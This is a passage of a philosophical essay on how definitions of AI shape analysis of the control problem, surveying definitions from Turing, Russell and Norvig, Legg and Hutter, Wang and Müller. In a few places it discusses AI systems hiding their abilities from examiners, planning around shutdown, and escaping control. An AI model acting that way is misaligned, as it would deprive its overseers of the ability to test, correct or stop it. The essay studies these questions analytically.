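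A definition can also be biased towards control. In *Stop Saying "AI"*, Wood, Robbins and colleagues (2026) borrow a definition from the philosopher Luciano Floridi, in which an AI system can produce outputs "for a given set of human-defined objectives". Suppose a system counted as AI only while it was pursuing objectives that people had given it. A machine that replaced those objectives with its own would no longer be AI, so AI could never escape control in that way. Floridi's definition probably avoids this problem because of the word "can", since such a machine might still be able to serve human objectives even if it no longer did.

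In a less obvious case, Wang argues that if intelligence is the range of problems a system can solve, machines may well become more intelligent than people, perhaps inevitably. If intelligence is instead a set of principles, people must understand those principles well enough to program them before they can build an intelligent machine. Wang infers that such machines would remain comprehensible however powerful they became, and that anything beyond human comprehension would be better called "artificial gods". On this view, the choice of definition seems to settle whether people will understand AI, which is one of Nyholm's dimensions of control. But the opacity of neural networks suggests that the inference is doubtful, so an author who defines intelligence by principles needs a separate argument that machines following known principles stay comprehensible.

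Complete neutrality is probably unattainable. Aguilera Briones, who proposes a procedure for judging definitions of artificial general intelligence, concedes that the procedure has values built into it and recommends disclosing them so that others can object. The word "AI" is not neutral either. Luccioni and LaCroix (2026), in *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?*, call it a thick concept, meaning that it both describes and evaluates, as "cruel" does. They argue that calling a system AI can suggest agency, autonomy or authority whether or not the system has any. Readers may still infer these qualities even when an author's definition excludes them.

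### Naming the risk instead

Schuett would avoid the problem of defining AI by dropping the term, at least from the provisions that define a law's scope. Existing definitions do not meet his most important requirements, and he doubts that any definition could meet them all, because the term covers systems with very different risks. He would have lawmakers name the source of the risk instead. That could be a technique, such as reinforcement learning (training a system by rewarding it), a use, such as facial recognition, or a capability, such as making decisions without human involvement. A law can combine these, for example by covering only police facial recognition systems trained on labelled examples.

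Schuett acknowledges that his replacements have some of the same faults. Industrial robots and vending machines can both move physical objects, so a law about that capability would cover both, despite their very different risks. The main advantage of the replacements is that they make it easier to tell what the law covers.

The proposal is harder to apply to the machines that worry Bostrom. Nobody can be sure which technique will produce them, and a fully general system has no particular use, so the definition would have to rely on capabilities. Schuett considers general intelligence too vague for a legal definition and suggests regulating capabilities that might lead to it, such as recursive self-improvement, which he defines as "an agent's ability to iteratively improve its own performance". The checkers programs that Wiener described in 1960 arguably had that ability.

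A philosopher can still use the idea by choosing a better capability. The phrase "systems that can recognise attempts to stop them and plan around those attempts" identifies the capability that raises the control question and requires no theory of intelligence. It is also neutral about whether such systems can be controlled, because a system might plan around a shutdown and fail.

### Whether AI is one subject

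The linguist Emily Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, raises the more basic objection that the term has never referred to a "coherent set of technologies". McCarthy and his colleagues needed a label to sell a varied research programme to a funder in the 1950s, and people now apply it to software that predicts protein shapes, plays chess, transcribes speech, recommends products, matches photographs of faces and generates text. In Bender's view, the common name creates the illusion that one flexible thing can do all of this, when these are separate systems built for separate purposes.

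That last claim doesn't fit today's technology well, since developers build general-purpose language models for more than one job. But the rest of the objection still holds, because the existence of general models doesn't make a face-matching program and a protein predictor the same kind of thing, or give them the same control problems.

There is also evidence that the broad word "AI" makes research less precise. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (2026) reviews papers on public administration and identifies generic terms, including "AI", as their biggest source of technical imprecision. Researchers studied particular systems and then wrote about AI in general. Some listed the distinguishing features of AI without saying which systems had them, so nobody could check the claim.

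Luccioni and LaCroix divide the objection into three claims. People use "AI" for different things on different occasions, they have no agreed conditions for what counts, and the things they call AI have no common underlying nature. As the paper notes, none of these claims entails the others, so one can reply that an author can state exact conditions for a group whose members have no common nature. Arsenic, snake venom and carbon monoxide have little chemistry in common, but toxicologists can study them all as poisons because a small dose of each can kill. Luccioni and LaCroix also argue that policy on AI must fail if the term names no unified class of technologies. That seems too strong, since laws on poisons work fairly well.

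Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, makes a related point using Ludwig Wittgenstein's idea of family resemblance, on which the cases that fall under a concept can be linked by overlapping similarities without all sharing one feature. The legal scholar Daniel Solove treated privacy this way, and Sinha thinks the approach is also useful for regulating AI. It is less useful for a general thesis about control, because members of a family need not share the property that the thesis is about. Anyone defending such a thesis has to pick that property, such as the ability to act without step-by-step approval, and study the members that have it. This answers Bender, but it also concedes something to Schuett, because the argument then depends mostly on the property rather than on the word "AI".

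### Dropping the word and keeping the question

An author who drops the word "AI" must still say which systems the analysis covers. Wood and colleagues survey military systems, from software that recommends targets to swarms of drones, and argue that criticisms of one often do not apply to another. They conclude that people should remove "AI" from such debates as far as possible. But they needed a working definition of AI to decide which systems to survey, and they rejected a well-known alternative partly because it would count a toaster as AI. Bender declines to define AI but grants that discussions without a working definition "risk incoherence".

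Narrower words can also change meaning. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* gives the example of "chatbot", which ten years ago usually meant a script of hand-written questions and answers and can now mean a general-purpose agent. A finding about chatbots from 2016 may therefore not apply to those in use in 2026.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed an executive order to replace "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* that the order also gave Trump's science adviser 60 days to draft a legal definition, so the new name had not settled what it covered. In December, Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies were still writing "AI". The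 new term also had an established meaning, so anyone who quotes a recent federal document on "super intelligence" in a discussion of Bostrom needs to check whether it means superintelligence in his sense or the software that the agency used to call AI.

Whether an author needs the word "AI" depends on how general the thesis is. Someone who asks whether recommender systems distort elections can write "recommender systems" throughout and never define AI. Aguilera Briones similarly notes that research on how systems behave and what risks they pose carries on without the label "artificial general intelligence". But an author who asks whether people could control machines that nobody has built yet has no products to name, and so needs a general description of the machines. Calling them "AI" helps readers recognise the subject, but readers will also bring their own idea of what AI is.

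## The main definitions of AI and what each brings into scope

Most well-known definitions of AI define either the research field or intelligence in general, which people and animals also have. Using one of them to analyze the control problem requires turning it into a condition that a particular system can meet or fail, and two authors can derive different conditions from the same definition.

### Likeness to people

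Turing's imitation test takes people as the standard. In the version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, a judge exchanges typed messages with a woman and a computer without knowing which is which. The computer passes if the judge does no better than chance at telling them apart. René Descartes proposed much the same test in 1637 and thought every machine would fail it, because a machine might utter words but could never reply sensibly to everything said to it. The encyclopedia's entry on AI still repeats Descartes's conclusion on the ground that no computer can hold a meaningful debate with a sharp toddler, which was a fair judgement before large language models but is now clearly wrong.

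The test lets people credit a machine with thinking on the same kind of evidence they have about one another, without first settling what thinking is. But Turing did not offer it as a definition. Wang points out that Turing treated passing as enough to show that a machine thinks, and conceded that a machine might think very differently from a person. In a 1998 textbook, the computer scientist Nils Nilsson nevertheless defined the whole field as the attempt to build a machine that passes.

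If AI must pass the Turing test, the definition covers fluent language models and excludes recommender systems, self-driving cars and, in Wang's example, visitors from another planet. The control question it raises most directly is whether people can tell that they are dealing with a machine. Turing expected a machine to make deliberate arithmetic mistakes during the test, since flawless answers would give it away. A machine therefore passes partly by hiding its abilities from its examiner. This is close to Bostrom's fear that a machine capable of strategic planning would hide its abilities in the laboratory. But a superintelligence that didn't hide its abilities would fail the test, so the definition would exclude it, even though Bostrom's control problem is about superintelligence.

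Conversation is only one respect in which a machine can resemble a person. Wang describes every system, human or artificial, by three sequences: what it perceives, the internal states it passes through and what it does. He then sorts definitions of AI by what has to match:

- **Structure:** perceptions, internal states and actions all have to match, which in practice means simulating the brain.
- **Behaviour:** perceptions and actions have to match, as in Turing's test, but the inside can differ.
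- **Capability:** the machine has to solve problems that people solve. Nilsson's "employment test" measures progress by the share of human jobs that machines can do acceptably.
- **Function:** the machine has to perform particular mental functions, such as planning or learning, in the sense of getting from a problem to a solution much as a person would.
- **Principle:** the machine's behaviour as a whole has to depend on its experience as a whole in the way that a person's does, even if its experiences and actions are nothing like a person's.

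Wang argues that progress towards one of these goals need not bring progress towards another. A perfect simulation of an accountant's brain might be no better than the accountant at any job, while a machine with nothing like a brain could do most jobs. Someone worried about what machines could do to people will probably care more about capability than about the other four.

### The Dartmouth proposal

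The name "artificial intelligence" comes from a 1955 proposal by McCarthy, Marvin Minsky, Nathaniel Rochester and Claude Shannon for a summer workshop at Dartmouth College. They conjectured that learning and every other feature of intelligence could in principle be described so exactly "that a machine can be made to simulate it". Rapaport (2020), in *What Is Artificial Intelligence?*, treats this conjecture as a definition of what the field set out to do. He likes it because it doesn't use people as the standard, although the proposal goes on to mention problems "now reserved for humans".

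A conjecture about what is possible doesn't determine which machines count as AI. On the most natural reading, a program is AI if it simulates some feature of intelligence. That includes Logic Theorist, a program by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon that proved elementary theorems of logic, as well as Wiener's checkers programs and any spam filter that learns. If a program had to simulate every feature of intelligence, nothing in 1956 would have qualified, and people could still argue about whether anything does today.

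Describing a skill exactly before building a machine that has it matters for control, because people then understand the machine at least that far. Machine learning reversed this order. Engineers can describe the training procedure exactly, but nobody has described all the skills that a language model acquires from it. Defining AI as the simulation of fully described skills would therefore exclude the systems whose opacity worries Nyholm. Defenders of the proposal could answer that describing the training procedure is enough, but the conjecture would then no longer imply most of the understanding that comes from describing the skills themselves.

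Minsky's later, shorter definition, which Rapaport also quotes, describes AI as the science of building machines to do tasks for which a person would need intelligence. Its advantage is that it concerns results, so it covers hand-written and trained programs equally. But a person needs intelligence to do long multiplication, so a pocket calculator counts as AI under this definition. The usual way to exclude the calculator is to count only problems that only people can solve. As Wang notes, a problem then stops requiring intelligence as soon as a machine solves it, which was McCarthy's complaint. This is a serious fault for the control problem, because a machine that could do everything people can do would no longer count as AI.

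### Rational agents

*Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a textbook by Russell and the computer scientist Peter Norvig, sorts definitions of AI by whether the field aims at machines that think or machines that act, and by whether it measures them against people or ideal rationality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives examples of the four resulting approaches. The philosopher John Haugeland wanted machines that think like people, with minds in the literal sense. Turing's test requires a machine to act like a person. The computer scientist Patrick Winston defended the aim of thinking rationally, and Russell and Norvig defend acting rationally.

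Mathematics can express rational action exactly, but not human performance. One framework also covers every program in the textbook, from simple reflex agents, which respond only to what they currently sense, to agents that plan, learn and communicate.

In Russell's version, an agent is a function *f* that takes everything the agent has perceived so far and returns an action. A performance measure *U* scores the states that the surroundings pass through as a result. *V*(*f*, *E*, *U*) is the score to expect from *f* across a class of environments *E*, and the perfectly rational agent is whichever *f* makes *V* as large as possible. Usually nobody can build it. An algorithm for unbeatable chess is easy to specify, but no computer could finish running it. Russell therefore prefers a standard that he calls bounded optimality. For a given machine *M*, the boundedly optimal program is

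*P*(opt) = argmax *V*(Agent(*P*, *M*), *E*, *U*)

where Agent(*P*, *M*) is the behaviour that results from running program *P* on machine *M*, and "argmax" means the *P* that gives the highest *V* among all the programs *M* can run.

None of these definitions identifies which machines an analysis of control should cover. If AI means any agent in this sense, it includes thermostats, as Russell accepts. Hardly any AI exists outside toy problems if the term means a perfectly rational agent. Bounded optimality doesn't help, because it compares a program only with others that could run on the same hardware. A thermostat running the best program its chip can hold is boundedly optimal, while a highly capable planner with one wasteful subroutine is not. Russell proposed bounded optimality as a goal for designers, and it suits that purpose much better than deciding which machines count as AI.

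The framework is more useful for stating the control problem than for limiting its scope. *U* comes from outside the agent and need not match what anyone wants, so an agent can be perfectly rational and still do great harm. This was Wiener's worry about the purpose people put into the machine. However, the formula assumes that a definite *U* exists, which is more plausible for a chess program than for a language model.

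### Legg and Hutter's universal intelligence

Russell's formulas leave the designer to specify *E* and *U*. For a chess program, *E* is just chess, but a general agent would need an *E* that covers almost everything. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) make a single, fixed choice for both. They collected experts' definitions of human intelligence and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned this sentence into a formula.

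In Legg and Hutter's set-up, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent replies with an action. In one of their examples, a player guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed, and receives a dollar if the guess is right. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation and the dollar is the reward. With fair coins the best policy is always to guess one head, but an intelligent player would notice if the coins were biased and change the guess. Legg and Hutter use rewards because a machine, like a dog, may not understand an explanation of its goal. The agent's goal is always to collect reward, and the environment determines what earns it.

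The formula is

Υ(*π*) = Σ 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) × *V*(*π*, *μ*)

with the sum running over every environment *μ* in the set *E*. The symbols mean the following:

- *π* is the agent, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible action after any history of observations, rewards and actions.
- *μ* is an environment, treated as a rule that gives the probability of each possible observation and reward after any such history.
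- *E* contains all environments whose probabilities a computer program could calculate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
- *V*(*π*, *μ*) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment, a number from 0 to 1.
- *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it on a chosen reference computer.
- 2^(−*K*(*μ*)) is the weight that the environment gets in the sum. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.
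- Υ(*π*), the total, is the agent's universal intelligence.

Because Legg and Hutter limit the rewards, they don't have to decide how far ahead an agent should look. If the formula instead discounted later rewards at a fixed rate, it would favour agents with a certain planning horizon, and any horizon is too short for some task. Looking five moves ahead is enough for tic-tac-toe but not for chess.

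The weights follow Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8, nearly everyone answers 10. The polynomial 2*k*⁴ − 20*k*³ + 70*k*² − 98*k* + 48 also fits these four numbers and gives 58 next, but 58 would be wrong on an intelligence test. Legg and Hutter infer that using the razor is part of being intelligent. An agent that expects its surroundings to be simple should therefore score well on average, and it does if simple environments carry more weight.

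### Two agents, two environments

To see how the sum works, suppose there are only two environments, a simple one with *K* = 2 and a complex one with *K* = 5. Their weights are 2^(−2) = 0.25 and 2^(−5) = 0.03125. Agent A's expected reward is 0.9 in the simple environment and 0.1 in the complex one. For Agent B, the values are 0.5 and 0.9.

| | Simple environment (weight 0.25) | Complex environment (weight 0.03125) | Universal intelligence |
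|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.225 + 0.003 = 0.228 |
| Agent B | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.125 + 0.028 = 0.153 |

Agent A is more intelligent than B, even though B has the higher unweighted average (0.7 against 0.5), because the simple environment counts eight times as much as the complex one. Even a perfect score in the complex environment would raise B's total only to 0.156.

The formula ranks A above B but doesn't determine whether either of them is AI. A cut-off at 0.2 would include only A, and a cut-off at 0.1 would include both. The mathematics gives no reason to prefer either cut-off, because it measures degrees of intelligence without defining a point at which intelligence begins. Even an agent that acts at random gets some reward in easy environments. Setting the cut-off at the human level doesn't help much, since Legg and Hutter don't know how high a person would score. They suspect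 the score might not be that high compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the brain is specialised for human senses. The author of an analysis therefore has to choose a cut-off that suits its purpose.

This ranking may be wrong for an analysis of control. If the complex environment is the task of running a country's power grid, or of staying switched on while an engineer tries to switch the system off, agent B is the one to worry about. Legg and Hutter discuss a real specialist, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion in 1997. Because it is superb at chess but useless at everything else, it scores below a very basic learner that keeps a table of how well each action has worked, picks the best one nine times out of ten and otherwise acts at random. That is the right result for a measure of generality, but Wiener's missile machine is also a specialist,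 and a low score would not make it safe.

The measure suits Bostrom's question much better. A system with a very high score would do well at almost any goal that came with a reward, including goals nobody should give it, so the question becomes what happens when such an agent pursues the wrong one. Legg and Hutter also describe the agent with the highest possible score, AIXI, a theoretical construction of Hutter's that no computer can run exactly. At every step, AIXI weights each environment it might be in by simplicity and by the evidence so far, then takes the action with the greatest expected reward.

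### Objections to the measure

Nobody can calculate *K* in general, so nobody can calculate Υ. Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* that this makes it hard to build a practical test. Legg and Hutter answer that a definition isn't a test. Mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no significant regularity, and the definition is respectable even though nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity. Philosophers can work with a quantity they can't measure, but they still have to know roughly how real systems compare, and Legg and Hutter concede that a ranking is usually hard to establish for complicated agents.

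*K* also depends on the choice of reference computer. Legg and Hutter reply that switching computers changes *K* by at most a constant, which is small for any reasonable choice. But a small constant can matter when the complexities are also small. If another computer swapped the toy environments' values to 5 and 2, a shift of three bits each, agent A would score 0.053 and agent B 0.241, reversing their ranking.

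Other critics reject the weights altogether. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions in many environments but does not accept Occam's razor as the basis for the formula. Without the razor, the result of the toy case is no longer settled, since equal weights would put B ahead.

Wang objects that Legg and Hutter's measure leaves out time and memory. They did this deliberately, calling the addition of resource limits to a definition of intelligence "either superfluous, or wrong" because people don't normally judge intelligence by the resources it uses. Wang replies that every intelligence test he knows of has a time limit, and that people don't think it intelligent to try every possibility and pick the best, which is roughly what AIXI does. On this point, Wang's view suits an analysis of the control problem better.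 A measure that leaves out speed could rank a machine that needs a billion years to plan its escape above one that needs an afternoon, even though only the second could escape in practice.

Wang's other objection is weaker. He writes that in Legg and Hutter's framework an agent's actions can change its rewards but not its environment. That seems to be a misreading, or at least an overstatement. In one of their examples, a playground slide, an agent can rest at the bottom for a small reward, or climb for no reward and collect a larger one on the way down. Climbing changes where the agent is and what it can get next. The rule that determines how the surroundings respond stays fixed, but that would also be true if an agent seized a power station.

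### Adaptation with too little knowledge and time

Wang's own definition of intelligence is an information-processing system's capacity to "adapt to its environment while operating with insufficient knowledge and resources". Wang contrasts this with computation, in which a programmer states a problem as a mapping from inputs to outputs, finds an algorithm for the mapping and runs it. Computation fails if nobody can state the problem that way, if the system has no algorithm for it, or if the algorithm needs more time or memory than the system can spare. People constantly face such problems and handle them reasonably well, and Wang takes that ability to be intelligence.

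Wang's "insufficient" is a stronger condition than "limited", because a system with limited resources could refuse tasks that were too hard for it. Wang requires a system with finite processing power to accept new tasks at any moment, under time pressure and with no restriction on what the tasks are about. He also requires adaptation to happen within one system's lifetime, so the evolution of a species does not count. Adaptation need not succeed, so a system that adjusts sensibly to its past experience is adapting even if the future turns out differently and the adjustment makes things worse.

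Wang's definition includes people, animals, groups and any extraterrestrials who learn from experience. It excludes sorting programs and calculators, however powerful, because their abilities never change. Wang calls an unchanging ability "instinct" in an animal and "computation" in a computer.

More surprisingly, the definition seems to exclude many neural networks. Engineers often train a spam filter and release it with fixed parameters, so it applies the same mapping to every message. Wang considers deep learning poorly suited to learning in real time from data that arrives piece by piece. A language model's parameters also usually stay fixed after release, but the model can adjust to what a user tells it, and an agent that keeps notes can apply the lessons of one task to the next. It is unclear whether this is adaptation in Wang's sense or only a complicated fixed mapping.

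For control, the definition draws attention to systems that keep changing after people have tested them. Wang's own reasoning system may handle the same task differently the second time and reach a different result, because its beliefs and priorities have changed in between. A laboratory test of such a system is evidence about how it was when tested. Wang concludes that, for safety, regulators should treat systems whose design fixes their behaviour differently from systems that acquire their knowledge, including moral knowledge, from experience.

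Wang's distinction between intelligence and instinct is useful within AI, but it is a poor way to decide what counts as AI. Wiener's missile machine could finish learning in the laboratory, go into service with a fixed policy and start a war. By Wang's definition it would then be acting on instinct, so an analysis of intelligent machines would exclude it.

### The replies to Wang

In 2020 the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence* published a special issue of replies to Wang. The issue grew out of a survey on how to define intelligence, which had 567 respondents and was run by Dagmar Monett and Colin Lewis, two of the issue's editors. Wang mentions that the survey had identified hundreds of definitions. Such a survey is good evidence of how people use the word, which bears on Carnap's criterion of similarity. It provides little evidence on the other criteria, and Turing's objection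 to settling such questions by opinion poll still applies.

In *A Broader, More Inclusive Definition of AI*, the computer scientist Peter Stone (2020) accepts Wang's definition as one among many but not as the definition for the whole field. He favours what he calls a "big tent", in which researchers with different aims use different working definitions. He also argues that Wang's definition is less exact than it looks, because a reader needs two and a half pages of explanation to learn what "insufficient knowledge and resources" means. This criticism seems right about the sentence but a little hard on Wang, since few one-sentence definitions of difficult concepts could avoid it.

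Stone prefers the definition from a 2016 report that he wrote with a panel of colleagues, the first of the One Hundred Year Study on AI. It describes AI as a science and a set of technologies inspired by the ways people use their nervous systems and bodies to sense, learn, reason and act, though the technologies typically work quite differently. This is a sensible description of the field, but it would work badly as a test for particular systems because the result would depend on what inspired the engineer. If one programmer was thinking about neurons and another about statistics, they could write identical programs and only the first would count as AI, even though both programs would be equally hard to control. Stone would probably not see this as a problem, since he denies that AI is one thing and thinks governments should regulate specific technologies sector by sector.

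Rapaport complains that Wang defines intelligence but leaves out "artificial". The same is true of Legg and Hutter, whose agent can be a person pressing buttons on a keyboard. An analysis of the control problem needs to specify "artificial", because otherwise it would also cover how to control people, animals and committees. Adding "built by people" is easy, but companies would still meet that condition, since people build them too.

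Rapaport also disputes Wang's contrast between intelligence and computation. AI researchers have always used heuristics, which Rapaport defines as algorithms that solve a slightly different problem whose solution is good enough for the original one. A program can therefore follow a fixed procedure exactly and still cope when a perfect solution is out of reach, as Wang wants. If that is right, the boundary between Wang's intelligent systems and ordinary programs is much less sharp than Wang suggests.

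Rapaport proposes defining AI as "computational cognition", the branch of computer science that studies how much of cognition a computer can carry out. Cognition here includes belief, consciousness, emotion, language, memory, perception and planning, among other things. Wang had ruled out such terms as too vague, and Rapaport answers that making them precise is part of the field's work. Researchers can wait for that precision, but the vagueness is an immediate problem in an argument about control. A database arguably has memory, for example, so the definition may bring databases into scope.

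The reply from Cambridge, *Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2020), is more sympathetic to Wang's definition and proposes giving success at tasks a slightly larger role in it. People call an animal or a human expert intelligent partly because of what it gets done, and the change would also bring the definition closer to work on reinforcement learning with neural networks. Legg and Hutter's paper contains a good reason for caution. In their example, a man lays twenty ten-dollar notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note only by saying yes. After a dozen rounds any intelligent player says yes, but in the thirteenth round the man shoots players who do. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern may say no and survive. Actual success can be luck, so a definition that uses success should be based on what an agent could expect to achieve.

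With that correction, the Cambridge proposal probably improves Wang's definition for analysing control. A machine that keeps adapting but failing is usually less dangerous than one that adapts and succeeds. But the word "slightly" matters, because a strict requirement of success would exclude the self-driving car that can't recognise pedestrians, which was Schuett's complaint about definitions of that type.

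### Müller's broad definition

The philosopher Vincent Müller counts as AI any artificial computational system that behaves intelligently, meaning that it shows "complex behaviour that is conducive to reaching goals". He gives this definition in the 2020 version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics*, a survey of ethical problems. He defines a kind of system, so readers don't have to work out which systems count as AI from a definition of a field or of intelligence.

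Müller expressly rejects Minsky's use of humans as the standard. He wants to include both machines that excel at automating one task but learn and reason very little, and attempts to build a general agent, whatever technique they use. His examples include text analysis, game-playing, decision support and self-driving cars. Most industrial robots fall outside his definition because they follow a complete script with hardly any sensing, but he discusses them since his article also covers robotics.

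With a scope this wide, the first control questions concern everyday uses. Müller writes that people have arguably lost control of their data, and he discusses software that manipulates its users and decisions that none of the people affected can explain. As with the recommender system, in most of these cases people lose control over outcomes rather than over the machine.

The definition doesn't specify whose goals count. Payroll software, for example, behaves in complex ways that are conducive to the goal of paying everyone. If the employer's goal counts, nearly all useful software of any complexity is AI. Counting only the system's own goals would probably exclude payroll software, but also much of the data analysis that Müller wants to include. The definition also leaves open how complex the behaviour has to be.

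This does little harm in the article itself. Müller says that his discussion of how people use these systems would apply equally well if AI were merely the current form of automation, so not much depends on where AI begins. The early 2026 version drops the definition. Müller now finds it helpful in many cases to call AI systems "decision-machines" that may put rational choice into practice, which brings him closer to Russell and Norvig.

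Müller defines AI broadly, but his Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article limits the control problem to superintelligence, as Bostrom does. The article adds that humans would find such a system very difficult to control once it was in use, so most of the discussion is about giving it the right values at the design stage. If those values stayed stable, nobody would need to control the system further. This approach makes sense only for a machine that has values or something like them, and very few of the systems Müller's definition covers have them.

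## Separating AI from ordinary software

On one reading of Müller's definition, payroll software is AI because it shows complex behaviour in the service of a goal. That criterion therefore doesn't separate AI from ordinary software, and writers have looked for an additional one. The usual candidates are learning from data, inference, adaptation in use, autonomy, behaviour that even the developers can't explain, and the difficulty of the task. Having goals of its own is another candidate, but it raises enough problems to need separate treatment. All of these criteria have counterexamples, though some counterexamples matter much more than others for the control problem.

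### Learning, inference and adaptation

Learning from data is probably the most popular criterion for separating AI from ordinary software, since most of today's prominent AI systems do it. As already noted, this criterion excludes hand-written chess programs and includes a spreadsheet that fits a line to house prices. A defender can answer that fitting a line isn't really learning, but engineers fit a line and train a neural network in much the same way, by choosing numbers that make the errors small. The line has two of these numbers, while a large network has billions. To count only the network as learning, the defender needs a threshold between the two, which the idea of learning doesn't provide.

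In logic, to infer is to derive a conclusion from premises. A tax calculator does this when it derives a person's bill from their income and the tax rates. A definition of AI could exclude the calculator by requiring the conclusion to go beyond what the premises entail, as when a spam filter classifies a message unlike any in its training data. But this would also exclude theorem provers, whose conclusions follow strictly from their axioms, even though theorem proving is one of the oldest branches of AI.

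Wang's account of intelligence centres on adaptation in use. A web browser also adapts, since it keeps copies of recently visited pages, discards old ones when space runs out, and so becomes faster at whatever its user does most. Nobody calls this AI, yet a spam filter with fixed parameters usually counts as AI. An author can still ask whether a system changes after testing without making change a condition of being AI.

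### Autonomy and opacity

If autonomy means working without human involvement, it is a poor guide to what people ordinarily call "AI". A pacemaker works inside a patient for years without anyone approving each heartbeat, while a translation program does nothing until somebody gives it a text. The pacemaker is therefore far more autonomous by this definition, but it can be quite simple electronics, and people would more readily call the translation program AI.

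Opacity doesn't separate AI from ordinary software either. A forty-year-old payroll program whose original programmers have all retired may baffle the people who maintain it, while a decision tree learned from data may have only three branches and be easy to understand. Opacity also depends on who is looking and when. If opacity defined AI, an unchanged neural network would stop being AI once researchers found a way to read its parameters.

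Both marks can also fail the test of neutrality. For instance, if AI is opaque by definition and control requires understanding, then the definition itself rules out control. Milder versions, such as "able to run without step-by-step approval", avoid this by leaving open whether somebody could intervene.

### Difficulty and the AI effect

Most people regard a weather-forecasting program as ordinary software, even though no one could solve the equations of the atmosphere for tomorrow's weather with pen and paper. Writers who define AI by difficulty usually mean tasks that are easy for people but hard to program, such as recognising a face, which a toddler can do but programmers could not automate for decades. Their definition is therefore open to McCarthy's complaint that nobody calls a thing AI once it works.

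This tendency is known as the AI effect. While only people can do a task, doing it seems to be a sign of intelligence. Once somebody writes a program that does it, others see that the method involves a lot of searching or arithmetic, which doesn't look like thinking, and people conclude that the task never needed intelligence. For example, A*, a search method used in route planning, was plainly AI research when Nils Nilsson and two colleagues published it in 1968, while working on a mobile robot called Shakey. Few drivers today think of their satnav's route-finding as AI.

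People sometimes have good reason to stop calling a system AI after it succeeds. Before 1997, a reasonable person could suspect that beating the world chess champion would take a machine with wide general abilities. Deep Blue won without them, which showed that they weren't necessary. But this habit of reclassifying systems, known as the AI effect, is a bad basis for a definition, because a system can stop being called AI without becoming any easier or harder to control.

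A definition that stops counting systems as AI once engineers understand them well also biases the evidence about control. The systems still called AI will always be the poorly understood ones. Anyone who surveys them will find that people rarely have AI under control, partly because the successes are no longer counted as AI.

### A loan decision built three ways

A very small program can have some of these marks without the others. Suppose a bank asks each applicant whether they have a steady job, savings, and a clean repayment record. Each answer is yes or no, so there are 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 possible sets of answers. The bank builds its decision program in three ways.

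A manager writes a rule that approves the loan if at least two of the three answers are yes. A clerk makes a lookup table with eight rows, each ending in "approve" or "refuse". An engineer applies logistic regression, a standard statistical method, to the records of past borrowers. The method gives each answer a weight, adds the weights of the yes answers to a starting score, and converts the total into a probability of repayment. Suppose the weights are 2.1 for a job, 1.8 for savings and 2.3 for a clean record, and the starting score is −3. The bank approves the loan if the total is above zero, which means repayment is more likely than not.

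| Job | Savings | Clean record | Rule | Lookup table | Learned model's score | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | −3.0 | Refuse |
| Yes | No | No | Refuse | Refuse | −0.9 | Refuse |
| No | Yes | No | Refuse | Refuse | −1.2 | Refuse |
| No | No | Yes | Refuse | Refuse | −0.7 | Refuse |
| Yes | Yes | No | Approve | Approve | +0.9 | Approve |
| Yes | No | Yes | Approve | Approve | +1.4 | Approve |
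| No | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | +1.1 | Approve |
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Approve | Approve | +3.2 | Approve |

The three programs agree on every case. A definition of AI based only on decisions must therefore include all of them or none. A definition based on technique separates them, since only the engineer's program learned from data. But the clerk could have filled in the lookup table by running the learned model eight times and copying down its answers. The table would then contain the results of machine learning without using machine learning itself, and an author who defines AI by technique would have to decide whether a program's history counts or only how it works now.

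Only some of the differences between the programs matter for control. Anyone who has the eight rows, including the applicant, can predict perfectly what all three programs will output, so the bank's choice of program doesn't affect predictability.

These decisions are not equally easy to explain. The manager can give the reason two yeses are enough, if there was one. The table records no reasons, and if several clerks filled in its rows, they may not have shared one. The engineer can say that a clean record added 2.3 to the score and a job added 2.1, which raised it above zero. But the reason a clean record counts for more than savings depends on which past borrowers repaid, and perhaps nobody at the bank knows it.

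The programs differ most in who can correct them. Suppose the bank starts a hardship scheme and wants to lend to applicants with three noes without changing the other seven decisions. The manager adds a clause to the rule, and the clerk changes one cell in the table. The engineer can't make this change by adjusting the model's weights. To approve three noes and refuse a single yes, each yes would have to lower the score, so applicants with two yeses would score even lower and lose their loans. The engineer would have to write an exception by hand or use a different kind of model.

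With thirty questions instead of three, there would be 2³⁰ sets of answers, which is more than a billion. The manager's rule could still be one line long, but nobody could read the whole lookup table or check by hand that the three programs always agreed. The bank would have to test a sample, and how a program works would then be evidence about what it does in untested cases. So technique matters more for control as the number of possible situations grows, even for an author who cares only about outcomes.

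### Block's lookup table

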